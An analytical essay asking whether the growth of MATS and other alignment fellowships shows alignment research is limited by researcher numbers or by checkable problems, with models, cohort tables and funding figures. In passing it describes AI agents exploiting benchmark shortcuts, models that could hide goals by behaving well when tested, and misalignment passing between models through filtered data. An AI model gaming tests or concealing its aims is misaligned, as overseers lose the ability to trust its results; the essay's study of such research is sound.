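# The growth of MATS and other alignment fellowships as a test of what limits alignment research

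## What the fellowships are and why their growth is evidence

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Since late 2021, several fellowships have brought newcomers into this work. These are funded programmes of some months in which a junior researcher does a project under a mentor, often from an AI company or a research nonprofit. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs in Berkeley and London.

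Many people in the field think alignment research has advanced too slowly, but they disagree about why. Some think there are too few researchers, while others think the problems are hard to make progress on because so few have answers that anyone can check. The fellowships added researchers fast enough that their record can help decide between these views.

### Problems with and without a clear test

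A research problem is checkable if competent people can agree, at modest cost, whether a proposed answer is right. Lowering a model's measured rate of deception on a fixed test is an example. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), defined deception as stating something the model privately knows to be false when pressured. They took a small open model, measured it on several public benchmarks, and scored each attempted remedy by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

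closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the remedy, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. One further benchmark stayed hidden from whoever designed the remedy, to catch improvements that came only from training for the test, and a separate check disqualified any remedy that damaged the model's general abilities. These rules let people who disagree about why a remedy works agree on how well it scored. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents working as researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores and the humans could not.

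A claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to check. A model that concealed its aims would behave well whenever it recognised a test, so we would expect a clean record from both an honest model and a deceptive one. Nobody has a list of correct answers to compare against. Chen and colleagues put in the same class the related task of eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which means getting it to report what it internally represents as true. A person has to judge the results of such tasks, and a flawed judgment can let an error go unnoticed.

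Most problems lie somewhere between these two. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model supplies, a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. It scores methods from 0, no better than the weak teacher, to 1, as good as training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23, while nine AI agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most frequent answer to a mathematics question was often the correct one. The score was easy to check, but it took judgment to decide whether it still measured progress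 on the original problem.

### One cohort, from application to extension

Applicants to MATS first choose one or more tracks, or broad research areas. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes seven. Empirical covers machine-learning experiments on model safety, and Theory covers the mathematical and philosophical foundations. The others are Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building, which is for people starting new organisations. Much of this work is not alignment research in the sense used here, so a count of fellows overstates the number of new alignment researchers.

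For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked applicants for two long written answers and a twenty-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced on the Empirical track then took assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants next chose streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. Each track contains several streams. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interview candidates or set them a trial task, and rank the people they want. Applicants also rank streams, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to determine offers.

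Mentors therefore decide who gets in, and they have a large say in what fellows work on, though how large depends on the stream. In the Anthropic stream, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before submitting their preferences. In a stream on scheming, where a model only pretends to be aligned, the mentors set the direction. When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 fellows, about a quarter reported total control over their research direction, another quarter had picked from a list or received an assignment, and the rest fell in between. A fellow's topic is weak evidence of what that fellow would have chosen alone.

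The main programme lasts ten to twelve weeks, full-time. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and $8,000 on the others. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They also work with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project's progress and helps when it stalls. Around the midpoint, fellows write a research plan in which they explain the danger their project addresses, how the work would reduce it, and what they will deliver. They present their results at a closing symposium.

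Few projects are finished by then. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS (2026) bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work from the main programme. More than 80% of extension applicants get in. When MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension, fellows generally felt that ten weeks was just enough to build momentum, and many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could assess. A cohort's papers may therefore appear a year or more after it begins, and an early count will miss them.

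### Origin and numbering

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS as a trial in late 2021, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. SERI said it wanted more people working on alignment theory, by which it meant reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments. MATS later separated from SERI and is now an independent charity. Ryan Kidd, who took part in the trial and now co-directs MATS, described the change on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*.

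Cohort numbering starts with that trial, so SERI called the summer 2022 programme the second iteration. Winter 2023-24 is MATS 5.0, summer 2025 is 8.0 and summer 2026 is 10.0. A ".1" marks the extension that follows a cohort, so MATS 5.1 ran from April to July 2024, after the winter cohort.

### Similar programmes

Other programmes meet different needs. ARENA teaches technical skills to engineers who want to move into alignment, in a London bootcamp of four to five weeks. AI Safety Camp and SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) offer projects that people can join remotely. Pivotal and LASR Labs in London and ERA in Cambridge bring fellows together with other researchers for roughly ten weeks to three months. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) says that LASR puts its fellows into small teams that take a project to publication, and that ERA covers governance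 as well as technical work. Astra gives people five months at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, to move into full-time safety work or found an organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships with their own staff as mentors. Anthropic set up its Fellows Program to fund fellows for six months, aiming for each to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, offers a stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors but no access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Adding up the programmes' enrolments would count some people more than once. Naci Cankaya, now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had mentors at both SPAR and MATS.

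### Two explanations for slow progress

The labor explanation is that alignment research progressed slowly mainly because too few researchers worked on it. The fellowships are based on this reasoning. MATS calls reducing the risks from powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. Wen and colleagues also write that their exciting research directions far outnumber the researchers available to work on them.

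The checkability explanation is that alignment was slow mainly because too few of its problems are checkable. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth retold the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In research, streetlighting means working on a problem because progress on it is easy to show, when the important problem lies elsewhere. Wentworth has been a MATS mentor, so he knows the programme from inside.

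Each explanation names a different binding constraint, meaning the only input that would raise output if there were more of it. MATS wrote in its review of summer 2023 that "our limiting constraint is mentor time." If so, more hours from mentors would have let it train more fellows, but more good applicants would not have. The same review also said that money had capped the number of places, so it is not always obvious, even to the people running a programme, which constraint binds. The binding constraint can also change. Wen and colleagues expect that as AI agents take over proposing and running experiments, the bottleneck in alignment will shift towards designing good evaluations, a constraint close to the one in the checkability explanation.

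While the field was small, slow progress could be explained by a shortage of either researchers or problems with clear tests. An influx of people helps distinguish these explanations because it adds researchers while leaving the supply of checkable problems, at first, much the same. If researchers were scarce, work should speed up even on problems that are hard to check. But if the shortage was of checkable problems, the newcomers should work mostly on the existing ones and add little elsewhere.

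For that comparison to work, the influx has to be a supply shock, meaning a large, fast change in the number of workers caused by something other than what is being measured. If people had joined because alignment was already starting to make progress, the influx could not be used to explain that progress. Kidd told Haimes that funding began to arrive after funders realized how near human-level AI might be, which is some reassurance because that reason concerns AI in general and has little to do with whether alignment was going well. The distribution of newcomers across subjects is less like a supply shock than their total number, because MATS selects mentors partly by how much it expects their research agendas to reduce catastrophic risk, and so sends people towards work that already looks promising.

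Each fellow also comes with a stipend, a computing budget and some of an experienced researcher's time, so any rise in output may be partly due to these as well as to the added labor. The supply of checkable problems can grow too. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that AI systems doing empirical alignment research could test and improve the methods used to evaluate harder work. Human newcomers could do some of this as well. In that case more labor would, after a delay, produce more checkable problems, and a shortage of such problems would be partly due to a shortage of labor.

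## What each explanation predicts

A small model makes the difference between the two explanations precise. Take one subfield, such as work on detecting deception, and count its validated results in a year. A result is validated once others have replicated it, adopted it in practice or otherwise confirmed it, so publication alone is not enough. Let L be the number of researchers, r the number of validated results each could produce in a year with enough suitable problems, and V the number of checkable problems available that year. Then:

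validated results = the smaller of r × L and V

When r × L is less than V, labor limits output, and another researcher adds r results. When V is smaller, another researcher adds no results because the subfield has run out of checkable problems.

### Measuring the effect of more researchers

The output elasticity is the percentage rise in output for each one per cent rise in researchers. Percentages are awkward for large changes, since going from 50 to 60 is a rise of 20% but going back is a fall of 17%. Logarithms give the same answer in both directions:

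elasticity = ln(results after / results before) / ln(researchers after / researchers before)

Suppose each researcher can produce half a result a year (r = 0.5), the number of researchers doubles from 100 to 200, and there are 60 checkable problems. The subfield goes from 50 results to 60, although it now has enough people for 100. The elasticity is ln(1.2) / ln(2), or about 0.26. With 200 checkable problems, results go from 50 to 100 and the elasticity is 1.

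The elasticity of 0.26 is an average over two stages of growth. Until the subfield reaches 120 researchers, each newcomer adds half a result and the elasticity is 1. After that, it is zero. Early cohorts could therefore have been useful even if later ones were not, and a subfield that already had 130 people before the influx would have gained nothing from it.

### Other causes of a low elasticity

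Economists who study research usually assume that returns decline smoothly, without a hard cap. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, work from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of A. β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises, and λ measures how much more progress comes from extra effort at a given moment. λ corresponds to the output elasticity, so if λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress.

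Estimates of λ are often below 1, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call stepping on toes. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates, and Erdil and colleagues describe the result as fairly strong diminishing returns. An elasticity of 0.26 in alignment could therefore reflect duplication alone. A second doubling would help to distinguish duplication from a cap on the number of problems. If duplication were responsible and λ stayed at 0.26, going from 200 to 400 researchers would raise results from 60 to about 72, whereas under a cap of 60 problems they would stay at 60.

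Newcomers may also be less productive than existing researchers. If 100 existing researchers produce half a result each, adding 100 newcomers who produce a tenth of a result each again raises the total from 50 to 60, even with no shortage of problems.

Some research also takes time that extra people cannot shorten. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd roughly estimated how many researchers alignment needs. He assumed that the problem is as hard as the Apollo programme, which took 90,000 engineers and scientists nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He also assumed that the field would have three years and that AI would make each researcher 30 times as productive. Those figures imply 9,000 researchers. Garrett Baker replied with a saying from software engineering, that nine pregnant women cannot make a baby in one month. Kidd's estimate did not account for steps that must happen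 in sequence, and Baker argued that leaving them out will always make the field seem to have too few people. If Baker is right, doubling the number of researchers will raise output by much less than double, even in a subfield with many checkable problems.

The estimated elasticity also depends on how research effort is measured. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, a narrow measure of effort can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Suppose the number of fellows grows tenfold while the whole field and the number of validated results both double. The elasticity is then 1 if effort is measured by the size of the whole field, but 0.30 if it is measured by the number of fellows. Erdil and colleagues also found that often none of the available measures of effort explained progress better than assuming that effort had no effect, so a low estimate can come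 from poor data.

Comparing subfields avoids much of this problem. Duplication, weaker newcomers, slow sequential work and bad counts could lower the elasticity in any subfield, whether or not its problems are checkable. The checkability explanation predicts a high elasticity where checkable problems are plentiful and a low one where they are rare. The comparison is imperfect because duplication is probably worst in the subfields that newcomers crowd into. If those are the checkable ones, duplication will hide part of the difference.

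### Papers, results, subfields and careers

Papers are the easiest output to count and the least informative. A researcher can publish an argument, a preliminary experiment or a new method even if no one can confirm that it helps, so V does not limit the number of papers. If every researcher in the example writes one paper a year, papers double from 100 to 200 whichever explanation is right. The share of papers that become validated results is more useful than the count. With 60 checkable problems, that share falls from 50% to 30%, and with 200 it stays at 50%. But recent papers have had less time for anyone to replicate or adopt them, so a fair comparison has to cover the same number of years after publication for old and new papers.

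The total number of validated results across the field can be very misleading. For example, two subfields might have 50 researchers each, again producing up to half a result apiece. One studies behaviour that standard tests can measure and has 200 checkable problems. The other looks for hidden goals and has 10 checkable problems. Together they produce 25 + 10 = 35 results. If 100 newcomers all join the measurable subfield, the total becomes 75 + 10 = 85. The elasticity for the whole field is then 1.28, which appears to strongly support the labor explanation, even though the hidden-goals subfield still produces only 10 results. Subfields therefore need to be tested separately, especially those where checking is hard.

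Counting validated results favours the checkability explanation, because researchers in a subfield where answers are hard to confirm might make real progress that the count misses. Measuring adoption helps a little, since a company may use an idea long before anyone can prove that it works. Even so, a flat count is weaker evidence in such a subfield than in one with good tests.

The same example shows which subfields newcomers should be expected to join. With only 10 checkable problems in the hidden-goals subfield, a newcomer who wants a validated result has good reason to avoid it. If it had 100, the field would produce 50 results before the influx and 100 after it, however the newcomers were divided among subfields. Under the labor explanation, newcomers therefore have no reason to crowd into one subfield, and we would expect some to join each. One way to measure the spread is to sort projects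 by research theme, as Garg does for the projects and mentor streams of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Such lists reflect mentors' choices more than fellows'.

Careers are a slower signal. If labor is scarce, organisations in every subfield should want alumni and keep them in research. If checkable problems are scarce, alumni should stay longer in subfields where they can show results and tend to leave the harder ones. In an example Kidd quotes from another writer, a researcher called Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she has no traction, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, and ends up with small but tangible outputs and a feeling of progress. A high overall employment rate would fit either explanation,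 since companies also hire alumni for engineering and product work.

Mentors, jobs or money could be the limit instead, in which case more applicants would add little even in subfields with many checkable problems. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, similarly argues that institutional capacity is the main limit on automated research, ahead of how capable the AI systems are.

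| What to observe | If researchers are scarce | If checkable problems are scarce | If mentors, jobs or money are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Rise roughly in line with researchers | Also rise, but a smaller share becomes validated results | Rise with supervised and funded places, however many people apply |
| Validated results | Rise in all subfields, including those where checking is hard | Rise where checkable problems remain and stay flat elsewhere | Rise where newcomers get experienced supervision and continued funding |
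| Spread across subfields | Newcomers join hard-to-check subfields as well as checkable ones | Newcomers crowd into checkable subfields | Newcomers follow the agendas that mentors offer and funders support |
| Careers | Alumni find and keep research posts in all subfields | Alumni stay in checkable subfields and leave the others | Able alumni look for research posts, fail to find them and leave |

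### When crowding does not mean a shortage of problems

The most distinctive prediction of the checkability explanation is that newcomers will crowd into subfields where work can be checked. John Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting depends on this prediction. But newcomers could crowd into those subfields even if every subfield were short of people.

Deadlines are one reason for the crowding. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects each of its safety fellows to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, in less than five months. It also prefers work with a firm empirical basis. A sensible fellow would choose a problem with a quick answer, even if a slower one needed more people. The pressure can continue after a fellowship. Kidd has written that fellows ideally should not feel pushed to apply for competitive grants so early in their careers, and that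 he would like some of them to explore for one or two years without the pressure of a six-month grant. If longer funding led alumni to spread out across more problems, short grants would have caused the earlier crowding.

Funders can also cause crowding directly. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* says they prefer a few established directions to many speculative new agendas, and infers that they would want independent researchers to work within existing approaches. If so, a newcomer who needs a grant will work within those approaches, however many checkable problems there are elsewhere.

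People may disagree about what matters. Wentworth told Kidd that researchers favour areas such as oversight and evaluations because they are easier than theoretical foundations. Kidd did not accept that they are strictly easier, and attributed the difference in funding and interest to differing worldviews and clarity of scope. Worldviews are unrelated to checkability, but clarity of scope is close to it, since people can usually agree on what would count as an answer to a clearly scoped problem. Kidd's account is therefore partly compatible with Wentworth's.

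Looking at established researchers with secure funding and no deadline can partly separate these causes. These researchers should spread out if deadlines and grants caused the crowding. If they cluster in the same checkable subfields, a shortage of checkable problems elsewhere becomes a more likely cause, though shared beliefs about what matters could also explain the clustering.

### When researchers create checkable problems

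So far V has been fixed, but in practice researchers invent new tests, and a good test can supply problems for years. If each researcher in the subfield with 60 checkable problems adds a tenth of a problem to the yearly supply every year, 200 researchers would raise the supply from 60 in the first year to 80 in the second and 100 in the third, and validated results would grow with it. With 100 researchers, labor would have limited output to 50 in all three years. Comparing the two cases gives an elasticity of 0.26 in the first year and 1 in the third. A study of the first year would therefore support the checkability explanation and a study of the third would support the labor explanation, even though both measured correctly.

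Fellows have helped make a worry about hidden influences in training data at least partly testable. Anthropic describes a project in which its fellows studied subliminal learning, where one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student share a base model. Anyone with a new idea for blocking the transfer can now test it by training a student and measuring whether the trait appears.

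Benchmarks and datasets, which OpenAI accepts as final outputs, can also add to the supply of checkable problems. But a benchmark that measures something easier than the original problem would increase the number of problems that appear checkable without making the important ones easier to check.

It also matters who invents the tests. Kidd has observed that new research directions within an established approach often emerge while people iterate on old ones, which suggests that ordinary labor can add to V. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that senior, experienced researchers will probably be the main source of new ideas. If they are also the main source of new tests, V would grow at nearly the same rate without the fellowships, and any rise in results after a few years would owe less to the newcomers. Crediting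 the influx would require evidence that fellows created tests that other people then used.

### Whether existing agendas can absorb more people

Kidd (2025), the head of the largest fellowship, gave the clearest statement that alignment can use many more people. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he disagreed with the objection that there are too few good ideas to employ talent at scale, and listed agendas that he thinks "can absorb talent for high impact returns." They include AI control (how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users), scalable oversight (how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), mechanistic interpretability (how a neural network computes its answers), and unlearning (how to remove knowledge from a trained model). He also included governance, which lies outside alignment research as defined here. Kidd acknowledged a conflict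 of interest as the founder of a field-building organisation, and said the post had less support than he would have liked. He did not estimate how many people each agenda could take.

In the model's terms, Kidd claims that V is well above r × L in these agendas. If he is right, results should keep pace with the number of people who join, and the hundredth person working on AI control should find something worth doing that the first ninety-nine have not done. Later projects that are small variations on earlier ones, with few that anyone adopts, would be evidence against his claim. A lack of progress in agendas he did not list would not be.

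Kidd also argued that if he was wrong and ideas are the bottleneck, the field should take a "hits-based approach", backing many attempts in the expectation that most will fail but a few will succeed well enough to justify the rest. He suggested bounties, contests and incubators for new agendas, and more outreach, since most smart people work on something else. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Woods and Ace made the related argument that one of the new researchers might be only a year from the crucial insight. A commenter there disputed that a field's progress closely follows the number of people in it.

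This argument is hard to test over a few years. Suppose each researcher has one chance in a thousand of a crucial insight in any year. Over four years, 100 researchers have a 33% chance of producing at least one, and 200 have a 55% chance. Doubling the field would be well worth it, but the larger field would still have a 45% chance of producing none. Anyone who defends growth on these grounds can reasonably dismiss a lack of growth in ordinary results. But evidence can count against their claim only if they say how many researcher-years without such an insight would change their mind.

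A hit is also useful only if someone recognises it. More attempts help when ideas are scarce, but if ideas are plentiful and nobody can tell which ones work, a contest will only add proposals that nobody can rank. Kidd takes account of this by calling for more contests like one on eliciting latent knowledge, with well-specified problems and clear measures of success. When Kidd asked how to run a contest for plans to handle the early arrival of advanced AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposed a panel of perhaps five experts and advised accepting some arbitrariness. Expert panels can work, but they take time from the experienced researchers whom the fellowships already need as mentors.

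In the 2026 interview, Kidd said that "more shots on goal are good" but advised against moving people who are strong at developing existing ideas into the search for new paradigms. According to The Cognitive Revolution, his reason was that the field's central bets need more people because they will yield demonstrable results. That may well be good advice for a junior researcher. But a field would also allocate its people this way if checkable problems were scarce, so following the advice would produce crowding even if Kidd is right that the central bets are the most important.

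Kidd's critics doubt that extra people will end up on the right problems. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a commenter named Jeremy argued that new people are hard to keep on the important problems and tend to drift towards easier, useless ones, and said this had happened at MATS. He later called his comment low-effort criticism without argument and praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but he still thought most of the field had its priorities wrong. Another commenter thought new organisations are valuable when they take up problems everyone else has dropped, and worried that Kidd's advice would lead to a "5th evals company or the 4th interp lab."

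Both objections could be true even if ideas haven't run out. Jeremy's could hold in a field with hundreds of good problems, if incentives keep steering people away from them. If ideas run out first, newcomers would repeat existing work, and new agendas would appear at about the same rate however many people join. If checkable problems run out first, there could be plenty of new agendas, but few would lead to confirmed results, particularly where tests are poor.

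The checkability explanation also predicts that if someone devised a trustworthy test for hidden goals, the researchers already studying such goals would soon produce many more validated results. The labor explanation predicts that the test would make little difference until more researchers arrived to use it.

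## Measuring how large and how sudden the growth was

To use the fellowships as a test, we need to know how many researchers they added, how quickly, and why. MATS publishes the size of most of its cohorts, so the number of fellows is fairly certain. Estimating how many of them would have become alignment researchers anyway is much harder.

### Fellows and applicants

MATS began with a 2021 trial that ended up with five participants, Kidd told Haimes. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows for the first full-scale programme, and MATS's *Winter 2023* lists 58 for the next. The two cohorts after that were hardly larger. Growth resumed in 2024, and MATS (2025) put each of the following two cohorts at roughly 80 to 90 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98. The winter 2026 cohort fell to 87, according to MATS (2026), and the summer 2026 cohort of 120 was the largest up to that point.

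The application counts below for summer 2024 onwards come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The two earlier counts come from MATS's reviews of those cohorts and may use a slightly different definition.

| Cohort | Fellows | Applications | Applications per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, late 2021 | 5 | – | – |
| Summer 2022 (2.0) | 31 | – | about 3 |
| Winter 2022-23 (3.0) | 58 | – | – |
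| Summer 2023 (4.0) | 60 | 461 | 8 |
| Winter 2023-24 (5.0) | 63 | 429 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 80–90 | 1,184 | about 14 |
| Winter 2024-25 (7.0) | 80–90 | 878 | about 10 |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 98 | 1,454 | 15 |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 87 | 1,296 | 15 |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 120 | 2,210 | 18 |

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes people who started an application but didn't finish it. Among those who completed every stage, about 7% were accepted, which matches 98 fellows from 1,454 applications. Adding up applications across cohorts would overstate how many people were interested, since rejected applicants can reapply and MATS routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

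Applications to MATS rose by 87% between summer 2024 and summer 2026, while the number of fellows rose by about 40%, so a shortage of willing people did not limit its growth. A shortage of willing mentors did not limit it either, at least in winter 2024-25, when prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows and MATS expected to accept 80.

Adding up the cohorts also gives slightly too many people. The total through winter 2026 is about 570, but MATS counted 527 alumni in its announcement for autumn 2026. The gap was also about 8% one cohort earlier, when the sum was about 485 and MATS counted 446 fellows. Repeat participants would explain at least some of the gap. By August 2026, MATS put the total at over 630.

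The fastest growth came at the start, when MATS went from five participants to 58 in little more than a year. The summer cohort then doubled from 60 in 2023 to 120 in 2026, or 26% a year. A second jump is under way because MATS now plans three cohorts a year, and it ran its first autumn cohort from September 28 to December 4, 2026. If the autumn and winter cohorts each match the 120 of summer 2026, MATS will take in 360 people over three consecutive cohorts, compared with 185 across the summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts.

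### The field they joined

Whether these numbers are large depends on how many people already worked in the field. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that technical AI safety research had grown from about 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. He estimated that governance, policy and other non-technical work grew even faster, from 100 to 500. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment research, since it includes topics such as protecting AI systems from attack.

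McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. He found 70 technical organisations and recorded when each began and, in a few cases, closed. An exponential curve through the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year. Doubling in three years requires growth of 26% a year, so the field grew faster after 2022 than over the whole period. A curve he fitted in 2022 predicted 484 people for 2025, and his new list had 620.

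The extra 136 people may be in the new list because it is more complete than the old one, rather than because of the fellowships or anything else that changed after 2022. The new list also has only one staff figure for each organisation, with no history. If every organisation that existed in 2022 had already had as many staff as it did in 2025, the field would have had about 400 people in 2022 and would have grown by a little over 200 since then, instead of 300. The real increase is probably somewhere between the two, because some of the older organisations have grown. The list also mistakenly includes the nonprofit Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another.

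A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the more basic objection that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations. That leaves out academics who do the same work under another name, and the commenter said many Chinese groups were missing too. McAleese listed 10 people at the commenter's own centre, where the commenter would have counted 18. Some staff at safety organisations work on other things, which inflates the count, but the commenter expected the omissions to matter more. McAleese agreed that his number was a proxy for the size of the field.

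After the winter 2023-24 cohort, MATS roughly estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. It worried that a programme of 60 people could unintentionally steer a field of that size if it supported too much of one kind of research.

By McAleese's figures, MATS was about as large relative to the field in 2022 as it is now. The summer 2022 and winter 2022-23 cohorts had 89 fellows, or 30% of a field of 300. The summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts had 185, or 31% of a field of 600. So MATS became a large source of newcomers within about a year and then grew at the same pace as the field.

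### How many researchers MATS added

Fellows' lasting effect on the field depends on whether they stay in it after the programme. It also depends on whether they would have come without MATS:

researchers added = fellows × share still in the field × share who would not have entered anyway

The cohorts from the trial through summer 2024 had about 300 fellows in total. Kidd reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety, which leaves about 240. Nobody can observe the last share directly, so the table uses three possible values and compares the results with McAleese's figure for growth, 300 people.

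| Share who would not have entered anyway | Researchers added | Share of the field's growth | Size of the field in 2025 without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 20% | 540 |
| 50% | 120 | 40% | 480 |
| 75% | 180 | 60% | 420 |

Even in the highest case, the field would have grown by 40% in three years without MATS. In the middle case it would have grown by 60%.

These figures are probably a little high. If the gap between cohort totals and alumni was as large in the early years, the 300 fellows were about 280 different people. MATS more recently reported that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field. Some of those work on governance, which McAleese counted separately. Of the 54 posters in the gallery for the winter 2026 symposium, eight (15%) were about governance and strategy. With all three corrections, the estimates fall from 60, 120 and 180 researchers to about 45, 90 and 135.

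The estimate of the field's growth may also be too low. The 240 alumni still in the field equal 80% of that estimate, before subtracting people who would have joined anyway. Arrivals through doctorates, direct hires and other fellowships, minus everyone who left the field, would then total only 60 people. More likely, many alumni work in places McAleese did not count, such as university groups, which supports the objection from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. If the field was twice as large in both years, it grew by 600 people, and the 120 researchers in the middle case would be 20% of that growth instead of 40%.

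Other fellowships brought in more people, but the size of the net addition still limits how much the field's output could be expected to change. In the middle case, MATS made the field 25% larger (600 people instead of 480). With an output elasticity of 1, that would produce 25% more validated results. With an elasticity of 0.26, as in the earlier example of a subfield that ran out of checkable problems, it would produce 6% more. In the lowest case, the two figures are 11% and 3%. Differences this small would be hard to detect while funding and the AI systems under study were also changing, though easier in a single subfield that received far more than its share of the newcomers.

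### The grants that paid for the growth

Most of the money came from one funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which recommends grants that Good Ventures, a foundation, often pays. There was little to fund at first, and three grants for the trial totalled $195,000, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*.

The third cohort, in winter 2022-23, cost far more. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* records $2.0 million for it, and Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* lists another $1.5 million through a second charity. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy gave $0.4 million through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and Longterm Wiki lists $1.2 million through the second charity. Total support fell by more than half, from $3.6 million to $1.7 million,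 while the number of fellows went from 58 to 60. The size of a grant is evidently a poor guide to how many fellows it supported.

Funding again limited the number of places in winter 2023-24. Many alumni had said in surveys that they would have come for less, so MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which it estimated made room for about 18 more fellows. This increase is useful evidence because the decision had nothing to do with how well alignment research was going. But 18 people are too few to visibly change the output of a field of several hundred.

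Larger grants came later. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* together record $5.8 million for the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations totalling $6.2 million in 2024 and $20.9 million in 2025. The actual increase was smaller, because the 2024 list leaves out at least $2.4 million given to AI Safety Support for the programme. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied 96% of the 2025 total, including a single grant of $11.8 million in July.

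Some of this money went to more support for each fellow rather than to more fellows. In autumn 2026 MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. For winter 2027 it raised the stipend by 28% and doubled the computing budget on technical tracks. If the winter fellows produce more than earlier ones, the extra computing may be part of the reason.

MATS was not the only programme to benefit. Open Philanthropy also gave ARENA, the London bootcamp, about $1 million.

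### Whether this was a supply shock

MATS's growth was large compared with the field, and in 2022 it was fast. After a flat year, MATS grew more gradually, with a dip in winter 2026. To count as a supply shock, the growth must also have had an outside cause, and its causes are harder to classify.

Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but this did not immediately bring more people into MATS. Applications went from 461 for summer 2023 to 429 for the following winter. MATS had advertised the summer cohort more widely, including on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. But when it wrote about the campaign, it had not seen a massive influx from those sources. Applications nearly tripled in 2024, by which time MATS also had more money for places.

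ChatGPT and its competitors also gave researchers something new to study. Meg Tong, a fellow from the winter 2022-23 cohort, worked on a paper that found sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in five leading AI assistants. No such assistants existed a few years earlier. If output rose after 2022, better models may explain some of the increase, so a simple comparison could overstate the effect of the extra people.

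Funding has a similar problem. Kidd told Haimes that MATS chose its mentors with help from a committee of the same experts Open Philanthropy would consult, and that the funder gave more over time because it liked this system. If it liked the system partly because of the research that came out, then output caused some of the growth in fellows, whereas the test needs growth in fellows to affect output. The funder's growing belief that human-level AI was near does not have this problem, but it would also have increased funding for established researchers.

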